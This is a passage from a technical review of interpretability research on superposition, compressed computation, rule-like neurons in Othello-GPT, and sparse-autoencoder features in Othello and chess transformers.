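Two other experiments by Bereska and colleagues show that the number of effective features can change while the task stays the same. In the sparse parity task, the input is 12 bits and a signal that selects one of three groups of four bits. The network must compute whether the number of ones in the selected group is odd or even. The researchers trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons and varied the amount of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

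More dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, although Marshall and Kirchner had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that both effects have the same cause. When any neuron may be switched off, it is safer to spread each feature over several neurons, which makes the neurons more polysemantic but leaves room for fewer features. Narrow networks lost features sharply while wider ones were less affected, which supports this explanation. But dropout also reduced accuracy, so some of the missing features may be parts of the task that the network failed to learn.

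If this account is right, a researcher looking only at individual neurons could conclude that dropout had increased superposition when dropout had actually reduced it. Rotation and incidental polysemanticity create the same problem, but dropout is a routine training setting that differs between real networks.

The modular arithmetic experiment followed one network with 48 hidden neurons as it learned to calculate (*a* + *b*) mod 53, the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 53. The network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. In tasks like this, small networks often memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer correctly on new ones, which is known as grokking. The number of effective features in this network fell sharply just as it began to generalise.

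Bereska and colleagues interpret the fall as the network switching from memorising individual pairs, which takes many features to tell them apart, to using the rule, which takes fewer. They also found a correlation of 0.908 over training between *F* and the local learning coefficient, a separate estimate of a model's complexity, although the coefficient declined smoothly and *F* dropped abruptly. The training setup specifies a single random seed, so it is unclear how consistent the timing is across runs.

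The data and the network's width did not change, so neither can explain the fall. A network trained on a narrow dataset can still learn many features if it memorises examples instead of learning a general rule. A chess network's feature count may therefore depend on the amount of training as well as the range of positions in the data.

### A small model of general text

Bereska and colleagues also measured Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. It is small for a language model, but its training text covers a very wide range of subjects. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 entries for each part of the network, and a sample of 20,000 texts from the Pile.

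The highest count came from an early MLP layer, where about 21,000 dictionary entries were active. The paper's main text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. The layer's output has 512 dimensions, so *ψ* is about 11 or 20. Either way, the layer has far more effective features than output dimensions, whereas the list-processing transformers never had a *ψ* above 1.

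This contrast is consistent with varied data leading to more packing, but it is weak evidence for it. Pythia-70M also differs from the other transformers in size, task and training. The SAEs differ too. Those for the list tasks had only 100 entries, which caps *F* at 100. That limit did not produce the counts of 10 and 12, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. A fair test would keep the architecture and the SAE settings the same and change only the data.

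### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

Effective features measure what a layer represents, but not what it can compute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a task in which a small network seemed to do both. The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to apply a ReLU to each one using only 50 ReLU neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

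The simplest solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input causes no error when it is negative, since the correct output is zero, and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average error is therefore 1/6 for an active but ignored input, and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100 inputs. The trained network did better than this when inputs were sparse, and it used several neurons for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) likewise described the network as using its neurons polysemantically to compute each function.

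In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the improvement to an accidental feature of the design. Braun and colleagues had placed each input along a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions are nearly perpendicular, but any two typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and adds them to the output, so each output also receives a little of every other input.

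The target output was *x* + ReLU(*x*), where *x* is the list of inputs. If *G* is the table of overlaps between the input directions, the residual connection supplies *Gx* instead of *x*. The neurons have to make up the difference:

ReLU(*x*) + *x* − *Gx* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* = *I* − *G*

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The term *Mx* mixes different inputs, and nobody intended it to be part of the task. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03. When input 2 equals 1, the residual connection adds 0.03 to output 1, and the neurons have to subtract it.

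Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(*x*) + *Mx* so they could vary *M*. With the original *M*, this network reproduced the earlier results. With *M* set to zero and sparse inputs, it did no better than the solution that ignores half the inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it, so the advantage depended on the mixing itself, not just on mixing helping training find a better solution. With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

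The researchers could not fully explain how the network benefits from mixing. Its neurons mostly read and write along the 50 strongest directions of *M*. Weights calculated from *M* alone beat the 0.083 baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs without error bars. Even so, removing the mixing eliminated the network's advantage, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation. Neither the network's polysemantic neurons nor its loss below the baseline showed that it was computing 100 functions in superposition.

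The result also complicates the lesson of the toy autoencoder, because with clean targets the network dropped half the functions even though its inputs were rare and it had too few neurons. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks did share neurons under a similar shortage. One likely reason is that those networks had an output ReLU, which removed negative interference. The compressed-computation network sums its neurons' contributions without a final ReLU, so all interference reaches the output. In that respect it resembles the toy autoencoder without a ReLU, which never packed features.

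### Changing the loss

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both these compressed-computation papers, later helped show that the same task can produce sharing under a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection so that the target was exactly ReLU(*x*), then trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors (L4) instead of the square (L2).

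An L4 loss, which uses the fourth power of each error, gives large errors much more weight relative to small ones than a squared loss does. One error of 0.5 adds as much to a squared loss as 25 errors of 0.1, but it adds 25 times as much to an L4 loss as those smaller errors combined. Ignoring half the inputs causes a few large errors, while sharing neurons causes many small ones, so the L4 loss favours sharing.

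Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time, so two were active on average. With the squared loss, the network learned half the functions and ignored the rest, as before. With the L4 loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3% of the mean, compared with about 100% under the squared loss. The researchers also tried other exponents above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and all of them spread the error evenly.

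In the L4 network, each input strongly affects a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. Suppose only one input is active, with a value of 0.6. Its weights to the neurons in its set are about 0.34, so each of those neurons has an activation of roughly 0.2. Its weights to all other neurons are slightly negative, which keeps those neurons at zero. The output weights combine the activations to produce a large value only for the input whose whole set is active, and a much smaller value for inputs that share just one or two of the active neurons.

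If the same input is −0.6, the neurons in its set receive negative signals and stay at zero, which gives the correct output. The network also scales all its outputs down to about 81% of their correct size, so an input of 0.6 gives an output of about 0.49. This makes active outputs less accurate but reduces interference in the many outputs that should be zero.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activations that one input produced to another input's set of neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the second input's, so the choice of neurons identifies the input. They also rebuilt the network using only the list of sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas ignoring half the inputs gave a loss about 28 times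 as high.

Sets designed by the researchers worked almost as well as the learned ones if they overlapped only slightly, so which inputs share a neuron is largely arbitrary. A single neuron in this network is activated by about 11 unrelated inputs, even though the task is uniform and the network as a whole follows a simple scheme.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similarly large effect of the loss in experiments with small networks. They measured how much interference remained between features under the best linear readout, relative to the minimum possible for that number of features and dimensions. Networks trained with the L4 loss were within about 0.02% of the minimum, while networks trained with the squared loss had 19 to 32 times the minimum. Sets of random directions came almost as close to the minimum as the L4 networks, so the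 L4 result does not show that training found a clever arrangement.

The L4 result is good evidence that gradient descent can find a solution that computes more functions than there are neurons, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In the task studied, each output depends on a single input, and the function to compute is the one every neuron already applies, whereas a chess network has to combine facts, such as the positions of a knight and a queen. Chess networks also usually train with cross-entropy or another loss suited to moves and game results, so neither the squared-loss result nor the L4 result applies directly to them.

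*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studied a task that requires combining inputs. A network with a limited number of neurons had to compute the AND of every pair of sparse inputs, which is true only when both inputs in the pair are active. The network learned a solution in which every neuron contributed to every output, unlike the designs that theorists had proposed. If a specialist network detected attacks in a similar way, no small group of neurons would represent any particular attack.

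### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the size of networks that compute many ANDs or similar functions. They count the tasks that a single network design must be able to perform when only its weights change. If the design must be able to compute *K* ANDs and output the answers in any given order, there are *K*! possible orders, and each is a different task that needs different weights. Telling these tasks apart takes at least log₂(*K*!) bits, which grows in proportion to *K* log *K* and is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 ANDs.

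A layer that connects *N* neurons to *N* others has *N*² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, the network can hold a number of bits proportional to *N*². It therefore needs at least

*N* ≥ *c*√(*K* log *K*)

neurons, where *c* is a constant that depends on the depth and precision. Put the other way round, *N* neurons can compute at most about *N*²/log *N* such functions, up to a constant. Doubling the width allows slightly less than four times as many. The limit still applies if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half.

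Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. In the simplest version, each AND has its own random set of neurons, which overlaps with the sets for other ANDs. Each of the AND's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so the neurons fire only when both inputs are active. Averaging over the set and then discarding small values removes the interference from other ANDs.

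The full design assumes that at most two inputs are active at once. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor that includes 2^*v*. A chess position can have 32 pieces, and 2^32 is more than four billion, so a chess network could not use this design directly on piece positions. Other designs may scale better, and the lower limit does not rule them out.

The limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so a specialist network, which performs only one, may need much less width. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others that computes the AND of every pair of *d* inputs at once. When each input has its own coordinate, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log *d*. This growth is slow in theory, but for a million inputs the eighth power of log₂ *d* is about 25 billion, so the construction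 has little bearing on networks of realistic size. Neither result gives a usable estimate of how many features a chess network with 512 neurons could compute.

Hänni and others also showed that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read approximately from suitable layers with random weights, and that the error shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe that detects "the knight attacks the queen" in a wide layer may therefore be reading a combination that training never taught the network to compute. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network and comparing the two.

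## What individual neurons in Othello-GPT respond to

Unlike most of the calculation tasks, predicting legal moves in a board game requires a network to combine many facts about the same position. Researchers have studied one such network in unusual detail, a transformer called Othello-GPT that Li and others trained on Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board whose four centre squares start full. A move is legal only if the new disc goes on an empty square and traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every trapped disc changes colour. A player with no legal move passes. One move can therefore flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

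Li and others trained the network on 20 million games in which both players chose at random among their legal moves. Each game is a list of up to 60 moves, with no description of the board, and the network predicts the next move at every point. All legal moves, good or bad, are equally likely, so the best prediction gives each the same probability. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the network gives illegal moves little probability for most of the game, though this rises to 7.1% by the 58th move.

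Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Each of its eight layers has 2,048 MLP neurons, for a total of 16,384. Its data are very narrow, with 60 possible moves and one rule that determines which are legal, but it has 32 times as many neurons as the language model in which Bricken and colleagues found thousands of features.

### Mine, yours or empty

Li and others trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer reached 98%. This suggested that the network represented the board, but not as directions in activation space.

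Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy by layer 4. Labeling squares as black or white had been the problem. The network predicts moves for both players, so the direction for "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next, and no single linear rule for "black" can work on both.

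Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added a probe direction to the residual stream to change one disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. Another set of directions represents which discs the latest move flipped, and changing these directions also altered the predictions.

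### How much of the width the board needs

Each square needs a direction that separates mine from yours. All but the four centre squares, which are never empty, also need one that separates empty from occupied, so the board needs 64 + 60 = 124 directions. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, so all 124 directions could be perpendicular.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found no sign of backup copies of the board, which could have taken up some of the spare room. When they removed the two probe directions for a square and trained a new linear probe on what was left, the new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels.

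Representing the board may take even fewer than 124 dimensions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that compresses the activations to 104 numbers and still recovers the board with 99% accuracy. One likely reason is that squares are not independent, since a disc can only go next to discs already on the board. Lee and colleagues describe the compressed code as superposition, but they don't claim that the network itself stores the board this way.

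Other simple facts also fit. Corner discs can never flip, so 60 more directions could represent which discs have just flipped. Another 60 could represent the latest move, and another 60 could represent which moves are legal next. These would bring the total to 304 directions.

Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, guessed that the network packs features together. Thousands of neurons in each of eight layers write to the same 512 dimensions, and some detect very specific arrangements of discs, of which there are many. Nanda also acknowledged that the network might be far larger than the task requires.

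The number of neurons is weak evidence for packing, because many neurons can write to the same direction. A neuron that detects one arrangement of discs can raise the score of the move that arrangement makes legal, even if the arrangement has no direction of its own. The network's behavior late in the game is better evidence that the list of 304 features is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first read the whole board correctly. It may be using shortcuts at that stage, such as whether a player's discs surround an empty square, and these would be further features. Researchers have since searched for such features with sparse autoencoders.

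### A neuron for one legal move

Researchers name MLP neurons by layer and number, so L5N1393 is neuron 1,393 in layer 5. They name squares by row and column, and Nanda numbers the columns from 0.

L5N1393 responds when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. These three squares lie on a diagonal, so the player can legally move to C0 and flip the disc on D1. Nanda first noticed that the neuron responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was to move. Labelling the squares by colour makes the neuron look polysemantic, because it then seems to respond to two opposite arrangements.

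The neuron's input weights match this description, and so do the positions that activate it most. In the 1% of positions with the highest activations in a sample of 50 games, D1 always held an opponent's piece and E2 always held one of the player's own. But when Nanda plotted the full range of activations, many positions with this arrangement had negative activations. The arrangement seems to be necessary for a high activation but not sufficient.

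The board directions accounted for only 64% of the neuron's input weights. Its output strongly raised the score for C0, as expected, but also slightly raised the score for D1, an occupied square where no move is legal. Nanda concluded that the neuron was plausibly close to monosemantic, with some detail missing from the description. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a similar neuron in a separately trained 6×6 Othello model. That neuron detects that F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine.

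### A neuron that updates the board

Earlier layers compute the board state that L5N1393 uses. Computing which squares are empty is easier than computing who owns each disc, because a square stays full once a player has used it, while any later move might flip the disc. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* explains that the input for each move marks the square it fills, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions in the sequence.

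In a 2024 study, Lin and others took up both problems and concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". One of their examples is L1N421, a neuron in the second layer (layer numbers start at 0). If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4, which lie in a line below A4, towards "theirs". The opponent moves next, and from the opponent's point of view any discs that the A4 move flipped are "theirs".

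*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces the effect of neuron L1N421 at one early move. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being mine and theirs. After layer 1, it correctly classified C4 as theirs. L1N421 contributed about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from signals that the latest move was A4. The rule for A4 therefore explains 20–25% of the change.

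The case study then checked the rule in 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty when a player moved to A4, and the neuron did not fire. It fired in the other 44. In 37 of those, B4 and C4 were both theirs, as the neuron's output implied. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two squares was mine, so the neuron shifted the representation in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error by layer 4 at the latest.

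In five of the six games, the neuron's silence can be traced to another neuron, L0N377, which fires when B4 is still empty and cancels the signal from A4. Three attention heads send L0N377 a strong negative signal if B4 was played earlier in the game. The case study did not trace how an empty C4 silences the first neuron.

L1N421 has a single trigger, so it is not polysemantic, even though its rule is wrong in about one in six of the games where it fires. Two other neurons in the same layer supplied another 30% of the layer's effect on C4, and they also shift several squares in that column towards "theirs". Li and others trained the network with dropout, which Nanda suspects encouraged this kind of redundancy.

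### Counting the rule-like neurons

One can list every pattern that a neuron might need to detect to identify legal moves. Each pattern consists of an empty square, a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Each of the 60 playable squares has 15 to 18 patterns, for a total of 960.

Lin and others treated each neuron as on when its activation passed a threshold and off otherwise. They looked for neurons that were on exactly when the board contained at least one of a group of patterns that all made the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons, nearly all in the second half of the network, detected such a group with an F1 above 0.99. Together, neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns at that standard, and 90.6% with an F1 cutoff of 0.9. The total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the centre squares, which are never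 empty, so the coverage of patterns that can occur may be higher.

As expected, ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move, but only by 1.5% on average, and it hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower it. Lin and others suggest that they help even out the probabilities of the legal moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because edge and corner moves are rarely legal early on.

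Lin and others concluded that the network computes the board state and the legal moves by adding up many local rules. Each rule is specific to its square, so the rule for A4 does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They could not rule out that the network also learned a more general algorithm.

An F1 above 0.99 is strong evidence that a neuron has a single function, at least above the chosen threshold, because the neuron is almost never on without one of its patterns. But the search excluded any neuron that detects patterns for two different moves, which would count as polysemantic. The 610 neurons therefore show that many single-function neurons exist, but not how common polysemantic ones are.

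### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. For these trees, the questions could be about whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. Singh and colleagues used 6,000 games to fit trees of depth 4, in which each prediction relied on at most four answers.

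Each route through a tree is an AND of up to four conditions, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Singh and colleagues divided each tree's end points into those with high and low predicted activations and kept the routes to the high ones. The neuron's description is an OR of these routes, so the neuron should fire if the position matches any of them.

In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R-squared above 0.7. Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons above this cut-off. Simpler methods, including a weighted sum of a few board facts, predicted the neurons less well.

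To test whether the trees captured what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, or fixed them at their average activations, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A more specific test looked at individual moves. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that would make it a legal move, one as the target and the other as a control. They ablated every neuron whose tree gave a high activation for the target pattern. If the descriptions are right, the square should lose probability when only the target pattern makes the move legal, and keep it when only the control pattern does. The effect was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

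| Probability of the move falls below | Target positions | Control positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

Including the 12 squares next to the centre changes the first row to 5.8% and 1.5%. The tenfold difference for the outer squares is good evidence that the ablated neurons help detect the target pattern. But they are only part of the mechanism, because in about two-thirds of target positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability.

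The ablation also lowered the move's probability in control positions, by 0.031 on average, half the drop in target positions. A neuron that detects only the target pattern should be nearly inactive in control positions, so removing it should make little difference there. The drop suggests that some of the neurons also respond to something else. This could be a related pattern, such as another line that makes the same move legal, so the drop is not evidence that they respond to unrelated features.

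### Why a good fit does not show a single meaning

The 913 neurons are not necessarily monosemantic and the other 1,135 polysemantic, because a tree can predict a polysemantic neuron well. A tree's description is an OR, and its parts can be unrelated. For example, one route might detect that C0 is a legal move and another that the latest move flipped a disc on the far side of the board.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the cut-off can be. Suppose each condition, such as "D1 is theirs", holds independently in a third of positions, and a neuron turns fully on for either of two unrelated three-square patterns. Checking both patterns can take six questions, so a tree of depth 4 cannot describe the neuron exactly, but it can still reach an R-squared of about 0.88.

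Another neuron might detect a single five-square pattern: an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. The tree can ask only four questions, so it must leave one square unchecked. When the other four squares match, the fifth matches only a third of the time, which gives an R-squared of about 0.33. This monosemantic neuron therefore fails the 0.7 cut-off, which the polysemantic one passes easily. The squares on a real board are correlated, so the exact values would differ.

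Of the 960 patterns that make a move legal, 428 flip three or more discs and so need at least five conditions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss these long patterns, as well as neurons that depend on a continuous quantity. For example, a neuron that tracks how far the game has progressed could have one simple meaning and still be hard to predict from a few squares.

One could separate these cases by grouping the routes in each tree by the move or line they concern, then measuring how much of the neuron's activity comes from each group. Several routes that all make C0 legal could count as one feature. If the groups were unrelated, one could ablate the neuron in positions that match only one group at a time and record the effect on every move. This would show whether the network uses both responses, as the stricter definition by Barez and colleagues requires. For poorly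 predicted neurons, deeper trees or extra inputs, such as the move number, could reveal a single feature that the original trees missed.

Singh and colleagues released their trees but did not report how many routes a typical neuron has or how many of those are unrelated. Their closest evidence comes from neurons that fire when a disc on G2 has just flipped. Of the four neurons that best matched this condition, two shifted G2 towards "theirs" and the other two had different effects related to the same square. So neurons with the same trigger can have different effects, which cannot be seen from a description of their inputs alone.

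### Computation that doesn't fit local rules

Singh and colleagues think another reason for the weaker fits in early layers is that these layers build up the board through computations spread over many neurons. They cite 2025 work by Maar, who found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Singh and colleagues regard these circuits as a different kind of mechanism from the local rules that their trees describe.

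A transformer needs a mechanism like this because it cannot update a finished board move by move. The complete board for one move is available only in the middle layers, too late for the early layers to use at the next move. Later positions could instead use partial results, such as the directions that Nanda and colleagues found for newly flipped discs. The trees' inputs include the discs flipped by the latest move but not those flipped earlier, so the trees could fit a neuron poorly even if it had a clear role in passing on an older change.

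Even in layers 5 and 6, where the rules fit best, the clean neurons may result as much from the network's size as from its narrow data. Together, those layers have 4,096 neurons, more than four for each of the 960 patterns, so every pattern could have its own neuron. Nanda suggested training smaller versions with a narrower residual stream, which would increase the pressure to pack features together.

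## Features that sparse autoencoders find in Othello and chess sequence models

Linear probes can decode the board state from Othello-GPT's residual stream, so the network is a good test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained without labels. If SAEs recover what a network represents, an SAE trained on the same activations should also find the board state. In 2024, Robert Aizi reported that such an SAE found very little of the board state.

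Aizi trained a new copy of Othello-GPT on 640,000 games and fitted probes to its activations after layer 6. The probes gave 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares (empty, mine and yours). Aizi graded them by AUROC, the probability that a random position with the property scores higher than a random position without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the directions scored above 0.9 except the 12 for the centre squares. The sparse autoencoder's 1,024 features matched nine of the other 180 with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine were for whether a square was empty, the easiest kind of fact to compute.

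Changing the SAE's design and using earlier layers raised the total to 33. Aizi's network was also much weaker than the original, with an error rate of about 5% on legal moves, compared with 0.01%. But another group trained SAEs on the original network and got very similar results, so the weaker network is probably not the main reason for Aizi's results.

A better explanation is the penalty that keeps an SAE's activations sparse. Suppose "D1 is yours" and "E2 is mine" are both true, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate entries would each need an activation of 1, so a penalty on total activation would be 2. One entry pointing midway between the directions could produce the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). For five facts, the penalties are 5 and √5 (about 2.24). But combinations use up the dictionary quickly, since five squares with three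 states each have 243 combinations and only 15 separate facts. Training therefore favors entries for combinations that occur often. One of Aizi's entries, for example, fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white.

A sparse autoencoder's features could together encode the whole board even if each one represents a combination of squares rather than a single square. Testing for this requires a metric that scores several features jointly.

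### Scoring a dictionary against the board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced such a score in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) and tested it on Othello-GPT and a chess transformer, which both have eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Karvonen had trained the chess network on 16 million human games from the website Lichess for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). The network takes a game as input in the form of a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It is never given the board, but 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. A linear probe can classify each square into one of 13 states, either empty or occupied by one of the six kinds of piece from either side.

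As in Othello, these probes work only if the labels are relative to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took chess activations only at the full stop after each move number, when White moves next. For each game, they trained more than 500 SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 entries. They compared the entries with a list of board-state properties. The list for chess had 768 properties, one for each piece on each square, and the list for Othello had 128, one for each possible owner of each square.

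Their first metric, coverage, asks whether single entries match single properties. An entry counts as "on" when its activation *f*ᵢ exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum. For each property *g* in the list *G*, the metric takes the F1 of the best entry, then averages over the list:

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_*g* maxᵢ F1(*f*ᵢ > *t* · *f*ᵢᵐᵃˣ; *g*)

The researchers tried ten values of *t* from 0 to 0.9 and reported the best result.

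The second metric, board reconstruction, lets entries work together. In 1,000 games, the researchers found every property that was true at least 95% of the time when a given entry was on. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever at least one of its precise entries was on. The score compares the predicted board *P*(*x*) with the true board *b*(*x*) and averages over the test positions *D*:

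reconstruction = (1/|*D*|) Σ_*x* F1(*P*(*x*); *b*(*x*))

Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and four autoencoder features each detect that knight together with a different arrangement of pawns. Each feature fires on a different 100 of the 400 positions and nowhere else, so it has 100% precision but 25% recall, and the best F1 for the knight is only 0.4. The knight can still be reconstructed correctly in every position, because one of the four features fires whenever it is on f3.

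Real features can be harder to classify. Karvonen has described one in a chess dictionary that, whenever it is active, indicates a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. Above half the feature's maximum activation, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. The feature is therefore precise for the knight at any activation, but for the bishop only at high activations.

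### What the dictionaries recovered

The best scores in each category were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs were finding something the networks had learned. Reconstruction was much higher than coverage in both games, as expected if many entries stand for combinations. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an entry for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Aizi's low count is therefore weak evidence of how much of the board a dictionary contains. The SAEs still recovered less than the probes did. A second table in Karvonen and colleagues'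 paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

The Othello coverage score is probably too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, point out that the calculation leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so no dictionary can score above 0.667. If the 2024 score of 0.52 was calculated this way, the average F1 for the properties actually tested is about 0.78. The chess score may need a similar but smaller correction, since "empty" is only one of 13 states.

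Some facts can be guessed without knowing the board. The chess benchmark ignores pieces on their starting squares, because the place in the string indicates how early in the game it is. Including those pieces raised a first-layer SAE's reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52. A similar problem arises when testing whether the player to move still has a queen. The best entry had an F1 of 0.96 for the trained network and 0.93 for the one with random weights.

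The availability of an en passant capture is a better test. It is rare, and one SAE feature responds almost exclusively to it, with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The SAEs did worse on forks and pins, with best F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.33. The linear probes scored only 0.68 and 0.67 on these, so the network may not represent them linearly, or at all.

Another entry fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. Labelling the board relative to the player to move gives this apparently polysemantic entry a single meaning, as it did for the Othello neurons that seemed to respond to opposite colours.

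After publishing the paper, Karvonen applied the same two metrics directly to the networks' MLP neurons. Othello-GPT's neurons did surprisingly well, although the SAEs were better at reconstruction. This fits the earlier evidence of rule-like neurons in Othello-GPT, so part of what an SAE recovers from that network was already visible in single neurons.

### 736 facts in 512 dimensions

Excluding pawns on squares they can't occupy, the chess list has 736 facts about the board, and a linear probe recovers them almost perfectly from 512 numbers. Othello's board needs only 124 directions, so the same architecture has enough dimensions to make them all orthogonal, but too few to do this for the chess facts.

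Hardly any of the 736 facts are redundant. Each side always has exactly one king, so the last possible king square for each side follows from the other 63. No other fixed sum of this kind holds in every legal position, which leaves 734 independent quantities, more than weighted sums of 512 numbers can reproduce exactly. If the network adds a direction to the residual stream for each fact, some of those directions must overlap, and the probe must work despite some interference.

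If 736 directions were spread as evenly as possible over 512 dimensions, two of them would typically overlap by only about 0.024. With all 32 pieces on the board, the interference on any one reading would typically be about 0.14. A true fact reads as 1, so a cut-off at 0.5 would remove nearly all of the interference. If the interference behaves like random noise, about one wrong reading would remain in every ten positions.

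However, the residual stream must also carry other information, such as the text of the latest moves and an estimate of the players' skill. If that left only 300 dimensions for the board, the same calculation would give about 17 wrong readings per position. A trained probe can do better by exploiting the familiar arrangements of pieces that tend to occur in human games.

Those familiar arrangements also weaken the argument for superposition. A knight on f3 usually comes with particular pawn moves, so a probe could infer the knight from other facts even if the network had no separate direction for it. Such guesses would be much less reliable if the probe were tested on games of random legal moves. Karvonen notes that directions taken from probes can be used to edit the board state represented in both networks, and that their moves change to match. This is evidence that the networks use at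 least some of these facts.

### Shared parts for squares and pieces

The count of 736 also depends on each combination of piece and square being a separate feature. A network might instead represent the 64 squares and 12 types of piece separately, and combine one of each to represent a piece on a square. Simply adding the two would not work, because a knight on f3 and a queen on d4 would give the same total as a queen on f3 and a knight on d4.

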